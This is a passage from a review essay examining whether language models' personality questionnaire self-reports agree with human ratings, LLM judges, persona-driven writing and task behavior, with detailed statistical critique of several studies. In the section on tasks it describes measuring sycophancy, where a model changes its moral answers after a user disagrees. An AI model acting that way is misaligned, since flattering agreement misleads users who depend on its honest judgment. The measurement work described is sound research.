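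The content of the 19 verbosity statements partly explains the apparent contradiction between these figures. Few of the statements are about length, and most describe caveats, preambles, safety warnings and closing offers. A short answer with an unwanted disclaimer is therefore more verbose in this sense than a long answer to a difficult question. People's verbosity ratings correlate only moderately with word count (.44), while the judges' ratings correlate with it at .87, so the judges seem to have scored little except length.

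One model also accounts for much of the agreement on verbosity. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity is 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people also rated it the least verbose model. The correlation in Contreras's published per-model scores is .35 (.40 in the main analysis), and it falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. The main analysis is similarly sensitive, with correlations from .20 to .47 when one developer at a time is left out. The self-reports correctly distinguish one unusually terse model but are little evidence of how the other 24 rank.

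Vazire's distinction between more and less observable traits may explain why verbosity did best, since elaboration is easy to see in a text. The wording of the scales may matter as much. The verbosity statement about giving more context than the user asked for describes almost exactly what the raters judged. The other scales match their rating statements less closely. For instance, the guardedness scale includes "I tend to communicate in a way that is functional rather than personable", but the raters judged whether an answer held back from the request.

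### Whether the methods keep the traits apart

The next table shows how different traits correlate within each method. Contreras reports the three strongest correlations among the self-reports. The other values are approximate and come from the published per-model scores.

| Pair of traits | Self-report | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness, deference | .43 | .05 |
| Responsiveness, boldness | −.63 | .49 |
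| Responsiveness, guardedness | −.28 | −.75 |
| Responsiveness, verbosity | −.24 | .44 |
| Deference, boldness | −.28 | .09 |
| Deference, guardedness | −.64 | −.22 |
| Deference, verbosity | −.20 | −.24 |
| Boldness, guardedness | .21 | −.47 |
| Boldness, verbosity | .16 | .44 |
| Guardedness, verbosity | .09 | −.32 |

Campbell and Fiske expected traits to relate to one another in the same way whichever method is used to measure them. Here the two columns correlate at about −.11, so the traits relate to one another differently in the self-reports than in the ratings. Models that describe themselves as responsive also describe themselves as conventional, but people see responsive models as bold.

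The way Contreras scores the 100 statements may explain the results in the self-report column. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, but after the factor analysis all the statements on each scale were keyed in the same direction. Agreeing with any responsiveness or deference statement lowers the score on that scale, and agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity statement raises it. A general tendency to agree would therefore affect all five scales, as it would any questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items.

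Such a tendency would split the traits into two groups, responsiveness and deference in one and the other three traits in the other, with positive correlations within each group and negative correlations between them. All ten self-report correlations have the predicted sign. Their average size is about .32, so the tendency would account for roughly a third of the variance in the scores if it affected all scales equally.

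Some statements within a scale contradict each other. A model scores higher on responsiveness for rejecting "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also for rejecting the claim that it follows instructions exactly as stated. It scores higher on boldness for agreeing that it states things "plainly without qualifying language", and also for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Models that endorse both statements in such a pair are probably not reporting a habit.

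Contreras acknowledges that agreement bias may inflate the scales' internal consistency, which is .93 or higher, and advises reading boldness and verbosity as forward-keyed only. The study also reports that average scores on forward- and reverse-keyed statements differ only slightly, by at most .22 points. But comparing averages would not reveal a bias that raises some models' scores and lowers others', which is the kind Meyer and colleagues found.

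Agreement bias cannot be the only explanation. A single general tendency to agree would have put all the statements into one factor, and several of the ten correlations are weak. Such a tendency also wouldn't explain much of the low agreement with the human ratings. If a third of the variance in the self-reports is bias and the ratings do not share it, removing the bias would raise the average correlation only from .09 to about .11. A tendency to agree on some topics and not on others could lower the correlation more, but the published scores don't show how large that tendency is.

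Human raters tend to rate the same models as responsive, bold, verbose and unguarded, so their ratings seem to reflect a single impression of how fully a model engages with the user. Their ratings of responsiveness and guardedness correlate at −.75, which is larger in size than the agreement between people and LLM judges on responsiveness. Responsiveness therefore fails Campbell and Fiske's requirement that a trait correlate more with itself across methods than with other traits within one method.

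With reliabilities of .47 and .62, two sets of ratings shouldn't correlate above about .54 if their errors are independent. The errors were probably not independent, because the same raters scored all five statements for the same answers. A rater who found an answer evasive would have marked it as both generic and guarded. The two statements also overlap in meaning, so part of the correlation may be genuine.

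The 20 correlations between a self-reported trait and a different human-rated trait have an average absolute size of about .16, which is what chance would produce with 25 models if none of the measures were related. The largest, .48, is between self-reported deference and human-rated guardedness, and it exceeds every self-human correlation for the same trait. The largest of 20 chance correlations would be close to that size, so this one is probably not evidence of anything about deference.

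Verbosity is again the partial exception. Its self-reported and human-rated scores correlate at .40, higher than any of the eight correlations between verbosity measured by one method and a different trait measured by the other. It therefore passes the comparison across methods. It narrowly fails the one within methods, because human-rated verbosity correlates slightly more strongly, at .44, with both human-rated responsiveness and human-rated boldness. With 25 models, neither difference is large enough to be certain.

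The text measures don't support the self-reports either. Contreras correlates the five self-report scores with six features of the answers. Self-reported guardedness predicts word count (.46) much better than self-reported verbosity does (.12), and self-reported verbosity correlates most strongly with exclamation marks (.49). Five of the 30 correlations reach about .40, more than the one or two expected by chance, but none supports the intended trait. Four pair a trait with a feature that wasn't meant to measure it. The fifth links self-reported responsiveness to fewer exclamation marks, although an enthusiastic model should have used more.

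### Statements, scenarios and the Big Five

The 60 scenarios are a second kind of self-report, with five for each of the 12 tendencies that Contreras started with. Each scenario describes a user's request, and the model picks which of four responses it would be most likely to give. A model that agrees that it hedges a lot should also choose the more hedged responses. Across the 12 tendencies, the average correlation between models' answers to the statements and their choices in the scenarios was −.067.

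If two sets of questions from the same researcher about the same tendencies can rank the models in unrelated ways, a difference in format is enough to remove agreement. That could explain why the models' self-reports don't predict their open-ended answers, without any special failure of self-knowledge. Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* likewise cautions that dispositions models claim in self-reports may not carry over to realistic settings, because the phrasing of a prompt affects the output.

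The two formats differ, though, because responding to a statement means summarizing many conversations, while a scenario covers only one. Both formats also cancel much of the response bias, the scenarios by randomizing the order of their options and the original sets of statements by mixing positively and negatively keyed items. As with Meyer and colleagues' balanced scales, little trait variance may then remain, and scores with little trait variance can't correlate strongly with anything. The −.067 may therefore reflect a lack of trait variance in both sets of scores more than a conflict between the models' self-descriptions.

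Contreras also gave the models the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The largest correlations between the two sets of traits are boldness with extraversion (.53), responsiveness with extraversion (−.47), boldness with neuroticism (.45), and deference with agreeableness (−.42). None of the 25 correlations is significant after correction for multiple tests.

The first two correlations, the largest, are also suspect because agreement bias alone could have produced them. The full extraversion scale had a reliability of only .17 because the models tended to agree with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so Contreras used only the forward-keyed items. A tendency to agree raises the score on those items. It also raises the boldness score and lowers the responsiveness score, which matches the signs of the two correlations.

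### Responsiveness and what judges share with self-reports

Self-reported responsiveness correlates at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlate at .59 with each other. Someone who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would conclude that it is valid for this trait.

If all three measures reflected only one common trait plus independent errors, these correlations would be hard to reconcile. Let a, b and c be the loadings of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings on that trait, and suppose that none is negative. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings:

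- self-report and judges: ab = .53
- humans and judges: bc = .59
- self-report and humans: ac = .18

Multiplying the first two gives ab × bc = b² × ac. Since b² is at most 1, ac must be at least as large as this product:

ac ≥ .53 × .59 = .31

The paper gives .32, presumably from unrounded values. The observed .18 is well below either figure. The same conflict appears in the formula for trait variance with three methods, which gives the judges' ratings a trait share of .53 × .59 / .18, or 174 percent.

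To explain this, the judges and the self-reports would need a second source of shared variance that the human ratings lack or have much less of. Noise in the human ratings would not explain it, because random error makes c smaller, which lowers .59 and .18 in the same proportion and also lowers the bound.

However, 25 models are too few to establish that such a source exists. The observed correlation is .14 below the bound (95 percent interval −.36 to .07), so it could easily meet the bound in a larger sample. A separate test of whether .53 is larger than .18 gives p = .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. Contreras rejected a single common trait outright in the early version of the preprint, but weakened the conclusion to a suggestive pattern after fixing the scoring error.

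If the pattern is real, the models' average answer length, formatting and use of exclamation marks don't explain it. When Contreras controlled for these, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose from .53 to .67. Contreras suggests that post-training has given models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which they apply both when describing themselves and when judging others.

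A common standard can't explain the .53 correlation by itself, because the correlation is between models: those that claim to be more responsive also tend to write answers that other models consider more responsive. Something that varies from model to model must affect both the claims and the answers. It could be how strongly training has pushed a model toward the assistant's style, if LLM judges recognize that style and people pay less attention to it.

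General ability is another possible explanation. The responsiveness score measures only disagreement, so a model gets a high score by rejecting 29 loosely worded and partly contradictory statements. More capable models may reject more of these statements and also write answers that judges rate highly. Comparing the scores with the models' results on ability tests would be a simple check.

The judges may also give higher ratings to models that resemble them. Of the seven models with the highest self-reported responsiveness, five come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also made the judges. No judge rated its own developer's models, but GPT-5.4 could still rate Claude's answers higher because the two write alike. The correlation stays between .47 and .59 when any one developer is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single developer's models. Leaving out all three would be a stronger test,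 but only 15 models would remain.

Models also have strong assumptions about which traits go together, and these might influence both self-descriptions and judgments. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared the relations among 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, in millions of people's ratings of fictional characters and in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct as it wrote responses expressing each end of a scale. The two sets of relations correlated at .77, and the main dimensions in the model resembled warmth and competence, which psychologists had long known from people's impressions of one another.

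A judge with such a structure could infer responsiveness from a generally warm and competent tone. But people have nearly the same structure, which would tend to make human and judge ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain why they differ. It would explain the difference better if models rely on these associations more heavily than people do. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that they do, since models with a stronger internal structure of this kind also amplify the relations between psychological scales more in their answers (r = .68). If judges did the same, their ratings of different traits should correlate more strongly than human ratings do.

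The shared variance might also be valid, since the LLM judges may have noticed a real quality that the self-reports also capture. Human raters agreed little on responsiveness (item-level agreement was only .18), and many may have been unable to tell whether advice about a topic like rat poison suited the user's problem. However, the LLM judges agreed only moderately on this trait themselves. The average correlation between two judges was .53, below the .65 that Contreras had required in advance. To tell shared bias from shared insight, researchers would need a measure of responsiveness that doesn't depend on self-reports or LLM judges, such as whether users got what they needed.

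### What the sample of models, prompts and ratings allows

The self-report scores are precise because each rests on hundreds of answers, but the human scores are much less precise. Each model received between 17 and 57 ratings, spread over only 7 to 19 of its 100 answers, and the prompts behind those answers differed between models. A model rated on its answers about the steak and the fake license might look more guarded than one rated on its answers about crocodiles and litter boxes. The reliability estimates include this noise, but having people rate answers to the same prompts for every model would remove much of it.

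The 20 prompts also cover a narrow range of behavior. Contreras wrote them for an earlier list of tendencies and reassigned them to the five traits afterward, so some fit poorly. For example, the question about rat poison counts as a responsiveness prompt, though it seems to test caution. The human ratings on the four responsiveness prompts have a reliability of −.01, so their −.42 correlation with the self-reports is not good evidence of a reversal.

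All the prompts are short chat exchanges, and none involves a long task or tool use. The study also has no valid measure of refusal that works without raters, because the count of refusal phrases failed.

The five traits depend partly on which models took part. When Contreras repeated the factor analysis without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably. Its similarity to the original was .61, and the usual standard for calling two factors the same is .95. GPT-5.4 Nano is one of those four models, so both the definition of verbosity, the trait with the best evidence of agreement, and its main correlation depend partly on OpenAI's models.

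Contreras concludes that borrowed human vocabulary can't explain the gap, because the questionnaire asks about what models do. That rules out the vocabulary, but the questionnaire's one-sided scoring, its contradictory statements and the loose match between some of its scales and what the raters judged could still explain the gap. A better test would use balanced scales and ask the model and the rater the same specific question, such as how often the model adds warnings the user didn't request.

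## Models given an assigned personality: self-report, generated text and observers

Self-reports agree far better with other measures when researchers assign a model its personality. In the comparison of 25 models, questionnaire scores correlated at only .09 with human ratings. When researchers gave each of four models many different personas, questionnaire scores correlated at .67 on average with personality scores that a computer program estimated from the models' writing. However, the .67 is a correlation across personas within each model, and the persona prompt alone may have produced it, because the prompt was present during both the questionnaire and the writing.

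### Two questionnaires and 50 biographies

The strongest evidence that questionnaires can be valid for language models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, in which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

To get many respondents from one model, the researchers told it to answer as a person with a short biography. The 50 biographies contain no trait adjectives. One describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Combining the biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each one answered both Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The researchers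 put each item in a separate prompt and recorded the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The table shows average correlations between the two questionnaires for some of the models. The values for different traits ignore the sign.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
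| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |

Base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, show no agreement. Among the others, larger models generally do better. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and reading comprehension also help models imitate personality. If so, the same-trait correlation partly measures how well a model stays in a role.

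Response bias can't easily explain the high values. It would lower consistency on a balanced questionnaire like the IPIP-NEO, but GPT-4o's alpha was at least .95 on all five traits. Different biographies therefore change the model's self-reported traits, not just its tendency to agree with questionnaire items.

The models separate different traits less well. GPT-4o passes the required gap of .40 between same-trait and different-trait correlations, but its scores on different traits correlate at .42 on average, whereas the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. Perhaps a biography that suggests a pleasant person shifts scores on all five traits in the desirable direction on both questionnaires. GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlation of .84 is higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B's, but its different-trait correlation of .55 leaves a gap of only .28.

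A factor analysis also raised doubts about Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of the models that reached the required gap. Fewer than 45 percent of the IPIP-NEO's items belonged to the factor expected from human data, compared with more than 72 percent for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, although Mixtral's two questionnaires correlated at .80. Serapio-García and colleagues treat this analysis with great caution because their respondents repeat the same 50 biographies in different wordings. The repetition also makes the correlations less precise. A 95 percent interval around .90 would run from .89 to .91 with 1,250 independent respondents and from .83 to .94 with 50, so the convergence is strong in either case.

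But all of this convergence is between self-reports. A model that infers from the animal shelter that someone is kind will make the same inference on either questionnaire. The researchers also correlated the IPIP-NEO with 11 scales of emotion, aggression, values and creativity. For instance, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with the importance it gave to achievement. Those scales are questionnaires too, and the researchers acknowledge that the shared method could account for such results.

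### From questionnaires to status updates

To compare methods, they wrote the traits into the prompts using 104 adjectives, such as "timid" and "bold", and nine levels of intensity, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. Combining five traits at nine levels with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 personas, each with one trait specified.

The questionnaire scores followed these prompts closely. GPT-4o's median extraversion score was 1.02 at the lowest level and 4.90 at the highest. This mainly confirms that the model followed its instructions. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the IPIP-NEO to check that similar persona prompts have taken effect. Prompts controlled the scores less well when they set all five traits to an extreme at once. The gap between GPT-4o's median agreeableness scores at the lowest and highest levels then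 fell from 3.59 points to 2.44.

Next, the researchers kept the same personas but asked four models, one from each family, to write Facebook status updates instead of answering the questionnaire. They then scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates to estimate personality from text.

| Comparison | Methods | Information about the persona |
|---|---|---|
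| IPIP-NEO and BFI | self-report only | biography |
| IPIP-NEO and 11 other scales | self-report only | biography |
| Assigned level and IPIP-NEO | instruction and self-report | biography and adjectives |
| IPIP-NEO and status updates | self-report and scored text | biography and adjectives, both times |

Only the last comparison is between different methods. Its average correlation was .67, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people, and even the weakest model's correlation was above .38.

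The task made agreement easy, though. The prompt required each update to "reflect the person's character and description". When assigned extremely low agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 540B repeatedly wrote "I hate people". Status updates are also often statements about oneself, so this measure is closer to self-report than a count of refusals or a choice with consequences would be.

The persona prompt could also account for the entire .67. Let a be the correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score, and b the correlation between the assigned level and the score for the text. If the assigned level is all that the two scores have in common, they should correlate at about

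r = a × b

The table applies this to the average rank correlations for each model.

| Model | Level and questionnaire (a) | Level and text (b) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .96 | .68 | .65 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .95 | .78 | .74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .90 | .81 | .73 |
| GPT-4o | .97 | .82 | .79 |

The expected values average .73, slightly more than the observed .67. The comparison is rough, because a and b come from the 450 personas that vary the relevant trait, while the .67 uses all 2,250. Still, the figures are consistent with the questionnaire containing no information about the writing beyond what was in the prompt.

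A stricter test would hold the assigned level constant. For example, it would check whether, among the 50 personas with "a bit" of extraversion, those with higher questionnaire scores also write more extraverted updates. Researchers could run this test on the existing data.

In St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behavior. Text that a model writes to display a character described to it is only a first step toward testing this, and the researchers call for longer and more varied tasks.

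### Chatbots and the people who talked to them

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024 preprint, revised August 2025), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, used human observers instead of a program. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each with an assigned personality, and 500 people used them for five kinds of task. The chatbots filled in three personality questionnaires, and the users reported which traits they perceived and how good the interaction was. The chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with the perceived traits and with interaction quality.

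The three questionnaires allow the same kind of check as the IPIP-NEO and BFI, but only the comparison with users crosses methods.

Unreliable user ratings may explain part of the weak agreement. There were as many users as chatbots, so each trait rating probably reflects one person's impression of one conversation. If two users' ratings of the same chatbot would correlate at .30, correcting for this unreliability would raise an observed correlation from .20 to .37, still well below .67.

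Many tasks also don't call for a chatbot to show much of its persona. Someone who wants practical help may get much the same answer from an anxious chatbot as from a calm one, while the questionnaire would still record the difference. In the formula, a would then be high and b low. If a were .95 and b were .20, self-reports and users' impressions would correlate at only .19, even though the chatbot had the same persona in both measurements.

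The weak correlations with interaction quality give less reason to doubt that the questionnaires measure the intended traits. Users may not care whether a chatbot is extraverted, or some may prefer extraverted chatbots and others reserved ones. In either case, even an accurate measure of extraversion would fail to predict quality. The weak correlations are still a fair objection to using questionnaire scores to design a better chatbot.

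### Observers with a relationship to the subject

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, gave the job of observer to other language-model agents. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays a subject with a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five, which the prompt expresses in adjectives.
2. Another copy of GPT-4o plays an observer who is a friend, relative or colleague of the subject.
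3. The two talk in five everyday scenarios, and the observer always starts the conversation.
4. The observer rates the subject on 50 statements after receiving the dialogues. Separately, the subject rates itself on the same statements.

Each of the 100 subjects had 15 observers, five for each kind of relationship, and there were 7,500 conversations in total. The self-report prompt contains the adjectives but not the dialogues. Observers see the dialogues without the adjectives, so they can learn about the assigned personality only from what the subject said.

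Sixteen people also read five dialogues each and rated the subject. The table gives rank correlations, using the average of all 15 observers.

| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | Humans and self-report | Humans and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
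| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |
| Average | .95 | .79 | .37 | .59 |

The self-reports nearly reproduce the prompt. The second column is more informative, because observers who never saw the adjectives could recover most of the assigned profile. So the personas affected the conversations, at least when the subject was told to reflect its traits and the scenarios were designed to bring them out.

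Huang and Hadfi conclude that observers' ratings match human judgment better than self-reports do. The averages support this, but observers are clearly ahead on only three traits, and the whole study has only 16 human ratings. The 95 percent interval runs from about .13 to .84 for the observers' average correlation of .59, and from about −.15 to .73 for the self-reports' average of .37. Versions of the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 gave similar averages (.62 and .57 for observers, .32 for self-reports in both), but they add little certainty because there are so few human ratings.

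Observers' ratings were also numerically closer to the human ratings. For GPT-4o, self-reports differed from the human ratings by an average of 1.18 points on the five-point scale, while observers' ratings differed by 0.61.

The agreeableness ratings show where some of this difference comes from. Observers rated subjects 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the subjects rated themselves. One subject, Ethan, had the lowest possible agreeableness level. He rated himself 1.7, and observers rated him 3.0 on average. In a conversation with his mentor about dividing a project's resources, Ethan is unenthusiastic and not much help, but he apologizes for it and accepts the mentor's suggestion.

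Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training, which teaches models to act as users prefer, has biased the self-reports. I think Ethan's case is better explained by the self-report following the adjectives while the training keeps the conversation polite. The observers' agreeableness ratings still correlate at .84 with the assigned levels, so the ranking is largely preserved, but the most disagreeable personas come across as milder than their self-reports indicate.

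### How much extra observers add

Adding observers improved agreement with both the assigned profile and the self-reports, but most of the improvement came by five to seven observers. Conscientiousness leveled off at five, with correlations of .85 with the assigned level and .90 with self-report. Neuroticism reached about .85 on both with around seven observers. Openness stayed near .60 and .65 regardless of the number of observers.

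Huang and Hadfi compare the number of observers at which the ratings plateau to the five or so people in a typical person's closest circle. A simpler explanation is that each added observer tends to change the average less. The plateau doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all observers share.

Suppose the trait accounts for 40 percent of the variance in one observer's ratings. The table shows how strongly the average rating correlates with the trait, both when all the error is specific to each observer and when half of it is shared by all observers.

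| Number of observers | Independent errors | Half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .63 | .63 |
| 5 | .88 | .73 |
| 7 | .91 | .73 |
| 15 | .95 | .75 |

When observers share errors, their ratings level off with fewer observers and at a lower value, and adding more observers of the same kind barely helps. Human observers can also share errors, but 15 copies of GPT-4o given different names, ages and relationships have more in common than a person's friends, relatives and colleagues do.

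### Are these observers an independent method?

The observers don't see the persona prompt, which is an important difference from the self-reports. But the same model produces both sets of ratings, using the same 50 statements and answer scale. If GPT-4o tends to treat cheerful people as conscientious, that assumption can affect both a subject's self-description and an observer's rating. The same concern came up about the LLM judges in the comparison of 25 models.

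The observer also takes part in the behavior it later rates. Ethan's mentor thanks him, tells him not to apologize and calls his perspective valuable. A less encouraging partner might have drawn out more of the assigned disagreeableness. Human friends influence each other too, but here one model writes the scenario and both sides of the conversation.

Wording from the prompt could also carry over into the generated text. Ethan, who was assigned low extraversion, tells his mentor that trying something "new or adventurous" isn't usually worth the risk. "Unadventurous" is one of the standard adjectives for low extraversion. An observer built on the same model may be especially good at picking up this kind of overlap, whereas a human reader may notice only that Ethan dislikes change.

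The human ratings are the best check on these results. GPT-4o observers agree with self-reports at .65 to .90, depending on the trait, while people who read the dialogues agree with them at only .37 on average. The gap may come from assumptions that the GPT-4o observers share with the subjects, or from differences in reliability, since each person read five dialogues and the GPT-4o observers' average draws on 75. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a human panel and models from an unrelated developer the same dialogues as GPT-4o. If GPT-4o still predicted its own self-reports best when all observers had read the same number of dialogues, that would point to shared assumptions.

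### Why the results differ

All three studies used the persona for both the questionnaire and the other measurement. They differed in what the model had to do with the persona and in their observers.

| Study | Task | Observer | Agreement with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | write updates that reflect the persona | text-analysis program | .67 |
| Zou and colleagues | help a user with a task | the user | weak |
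| Huang and Hadfi | talk in scenarios that reveal personality | LLM agents | .65 to .90 |
| Huang and Hadfi | the same | human readers | .37 |

Self-reports matched the assigned personality almost perfectly in the studies that measured this. The results therefore depend mainly on b, or how much of the persona reaches the observer. b is large when the task invites the model to display its character, and probably smaller when the task has a practical goal.

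Some of the agreement in Huang and Hadfi's study goes beyond what the assigned levels predict. For conscientiousness, the predicted correlation between self-reports and observers (a × b) is .95 × .85, or .81, and the observed correlation is about .90. For openness, the predicted correlation is .53 and the observed correlation is about .65. The extra agreement may come from tendencies of the subjects' own that both methods detect, but it may also come from the prompt, because a level from 1 to 6 is only a summary of it. Two subjects at the same level can get different adjectives, and adjectives for one trait can affect scores on another.

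The range of the personas matters too. Personas that run from "extremely" low to "extremely" high can differ more than ordinary people do, and correlations rise with the range. If r is the correlation in an ordinary population and the personas' scores vary u times as much, with the same amount of scatter in the other measure, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

In humans, questionnaires and status updates correlate at .38. If personas varied twice as much as humans do, the correlation would be .63, and if they varied three times as much, it would be .78. With half the variation, it would be .20. So a model can exceed the human correlation even if its questionnaire is no more accurate.

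More realistic personas would make the comparison with people fairer. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) replaces lists of adjectives with material from interviews designed to bring out personality. It reports that the simulated scores varied more like human scores and predicted personality-related behavior. Interview material is also harder to copy into a questionnaire answer than "I'm extremely talkative", although it too would normally be in the prompt for both the questionnaire and the task it is compared with.

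Self-reports and behavior can legitimately share a common cause, since a real trait is supposed to affect both. The problem with a persona prompt is that the model can answer the questionnaire from the description, whether or not the description would affect its behavior elsewhere. High agreement under a persona prompt is good evidence about role-play, which is useful to someone who wants a chatbot to play a shy character. To study the model's own default tendencies, researchers have to measure it without the prompt, so that any common cause has to come from the model itself.

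## Questionnaire scores and behavior in tasks

When models answer without an assigned personality, their questionnaire scores barely predict what they do in tasks. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared the two, using tasks such as playing a card game, writing reference letters and advising users, and none found strong agreement. But some of the comparisons relate a score on one trait to behavior that reflects another, and some of the behavioral measures have flaws that could hide real agreement.

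### How each task produces a score

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Six models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then adapted four tasks from psychology, which give five scores.

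| Task | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn; good cards add points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | number of cards (risk-taking) |
| Word association | assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | how unevenly it assigns the good and bad words (bias) |
| Factual questions | answers in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | confidence minus accuracy (overconfidence) |
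| Factual questions, second look | sees its own answer and rates its confidence again | difference between the two ratings (inconsistency) |
| Moral dilemmas | answers yes or no, then answers again after a user takes the opposite view | share of answers changed (sycophancy) |

Each score also reflects things other than the intended trait. In the card game, the prompt tells the model to maximize its points, so the best choice is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 31 good cards are worth 10 points each and the one bad card costs 200. After k safe cards, the next card is worth on average

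[10 × (31 − k) − 200] / (32 − k)

points. This is positive for each of the first 11 cards and zero for the twelfth. A model that turns 20 cards may be drawn to risk, or it may have miscalculated.

The overconfidence score similarly depends on how much a model knows. If two models both report 90 percent confidence, but one gets 80 percent of the questions right and the other 60 percent, their scores are 10 and 30 points. Han and colleagues made the task harder by adding invented names to half of the questions.

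The sycophancy task never repeats a dilemma without the user's opinion, so a model that changes its answers at random appears to conform. A strong preference for "yes" or "no", like the response biases in other choice tasks, would instead make a model look independent.

### Associations within each model

Han and colleagues ran every questionnaire and task 27 times per model, using three system prompts, three temperature settings and three repetitions. For each model and task, they fitted a regression that predicted the task score from the questionnaire scores. They then checked whether each coefficient had the sign that research on people would suggest, for example whether higher self-regulation scores predicted less risk-taking.

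About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the expected sign. The published percentages work out to roughly 84 significant associations out of 350, with 44 in the expected direction, compared with 42 if the signs were random.

Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all associations, significant or not, the share in the expected direction was 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's share was clearly above chance. These numbers come from the September 2025 preprint of *The Personality Illusion*. The abstract of the 2026 version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the conclusions without giving effect sizes.

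These regressions use differences between runs of the same model, so they are a poor test of whether a model describes itself correctly. All 27 runs use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt, the temperature and the random choice of words, and the regressions already adjust for the first two. The questionnaires and tasks took place in separate conversations, a weakness that the 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, sets out to fix. Chance variation in one conversation can't affect another. So even if a model described its usual behavior perfectly, there would be no reason to expect its slightly more agreeable questionnaire runs to match its slightly more sycophantic task runs.

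If none of the associations were real, about 18 of the 350 would reach significance at the 5 percent level by chance. More than that did, which may be because prompts and temperatures affect both scores in ways the adjustment does not remove, or because the runs are less independent than the tests assume.

Han and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for large and small models. The coefficient of agreeableness for sycophancy was 6.61 among the large models, −10.46 among the small ones, and 0.91 among all 12. The first two were statistically significant, so a study of only one size would have found a clear relation, but its direction would have depended on the size. Each group has only six models, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

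### Personas that change the questionnaire

In the persona test, Han and colleagues tried to vary each model's scores by telling it to be, for instance, a character who is "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and then repeated the BFI and the sycophancy task. They used logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a run had used the persona or a default prompt.

Self-reported agreeableness predicted whether the model had the persona, but sycophancy in the task did not. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on agreeableness had about 52 times the odds of having the persona (coefficient 3.95; e^3.95 ≈ 52). The same increase in sycophancy raised the odds by only 3 percent (coefficient 0.03, p = .67).

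The single figure for sycophancy leaves out some variation. Han and colleagues tried three wordings of the persona, and the coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, some of them statistically significant. Even the highest is small, corresponding to a 38 percent increase in the odds.

A second persona, described as disciplined and goal-oriented, raised self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no reliable effect on the card game (−0.14 to 0.20). Conscientiousness scores identified this persona better than self-regulation scores did (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8). The two traits also overlap in people, but this result gives little reason to treat them as separate in these models.

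The adjectives for the agreeable persona describe kindness and cooperation, not a tendency to give in, so a compassionate character might still hold firm on a moral question. In this test, the persona had little effect on one kind of conformity, but it might have changed other behavior, such as how the model comforts a user or handles a complaint.

### Does a model have to resemble people?

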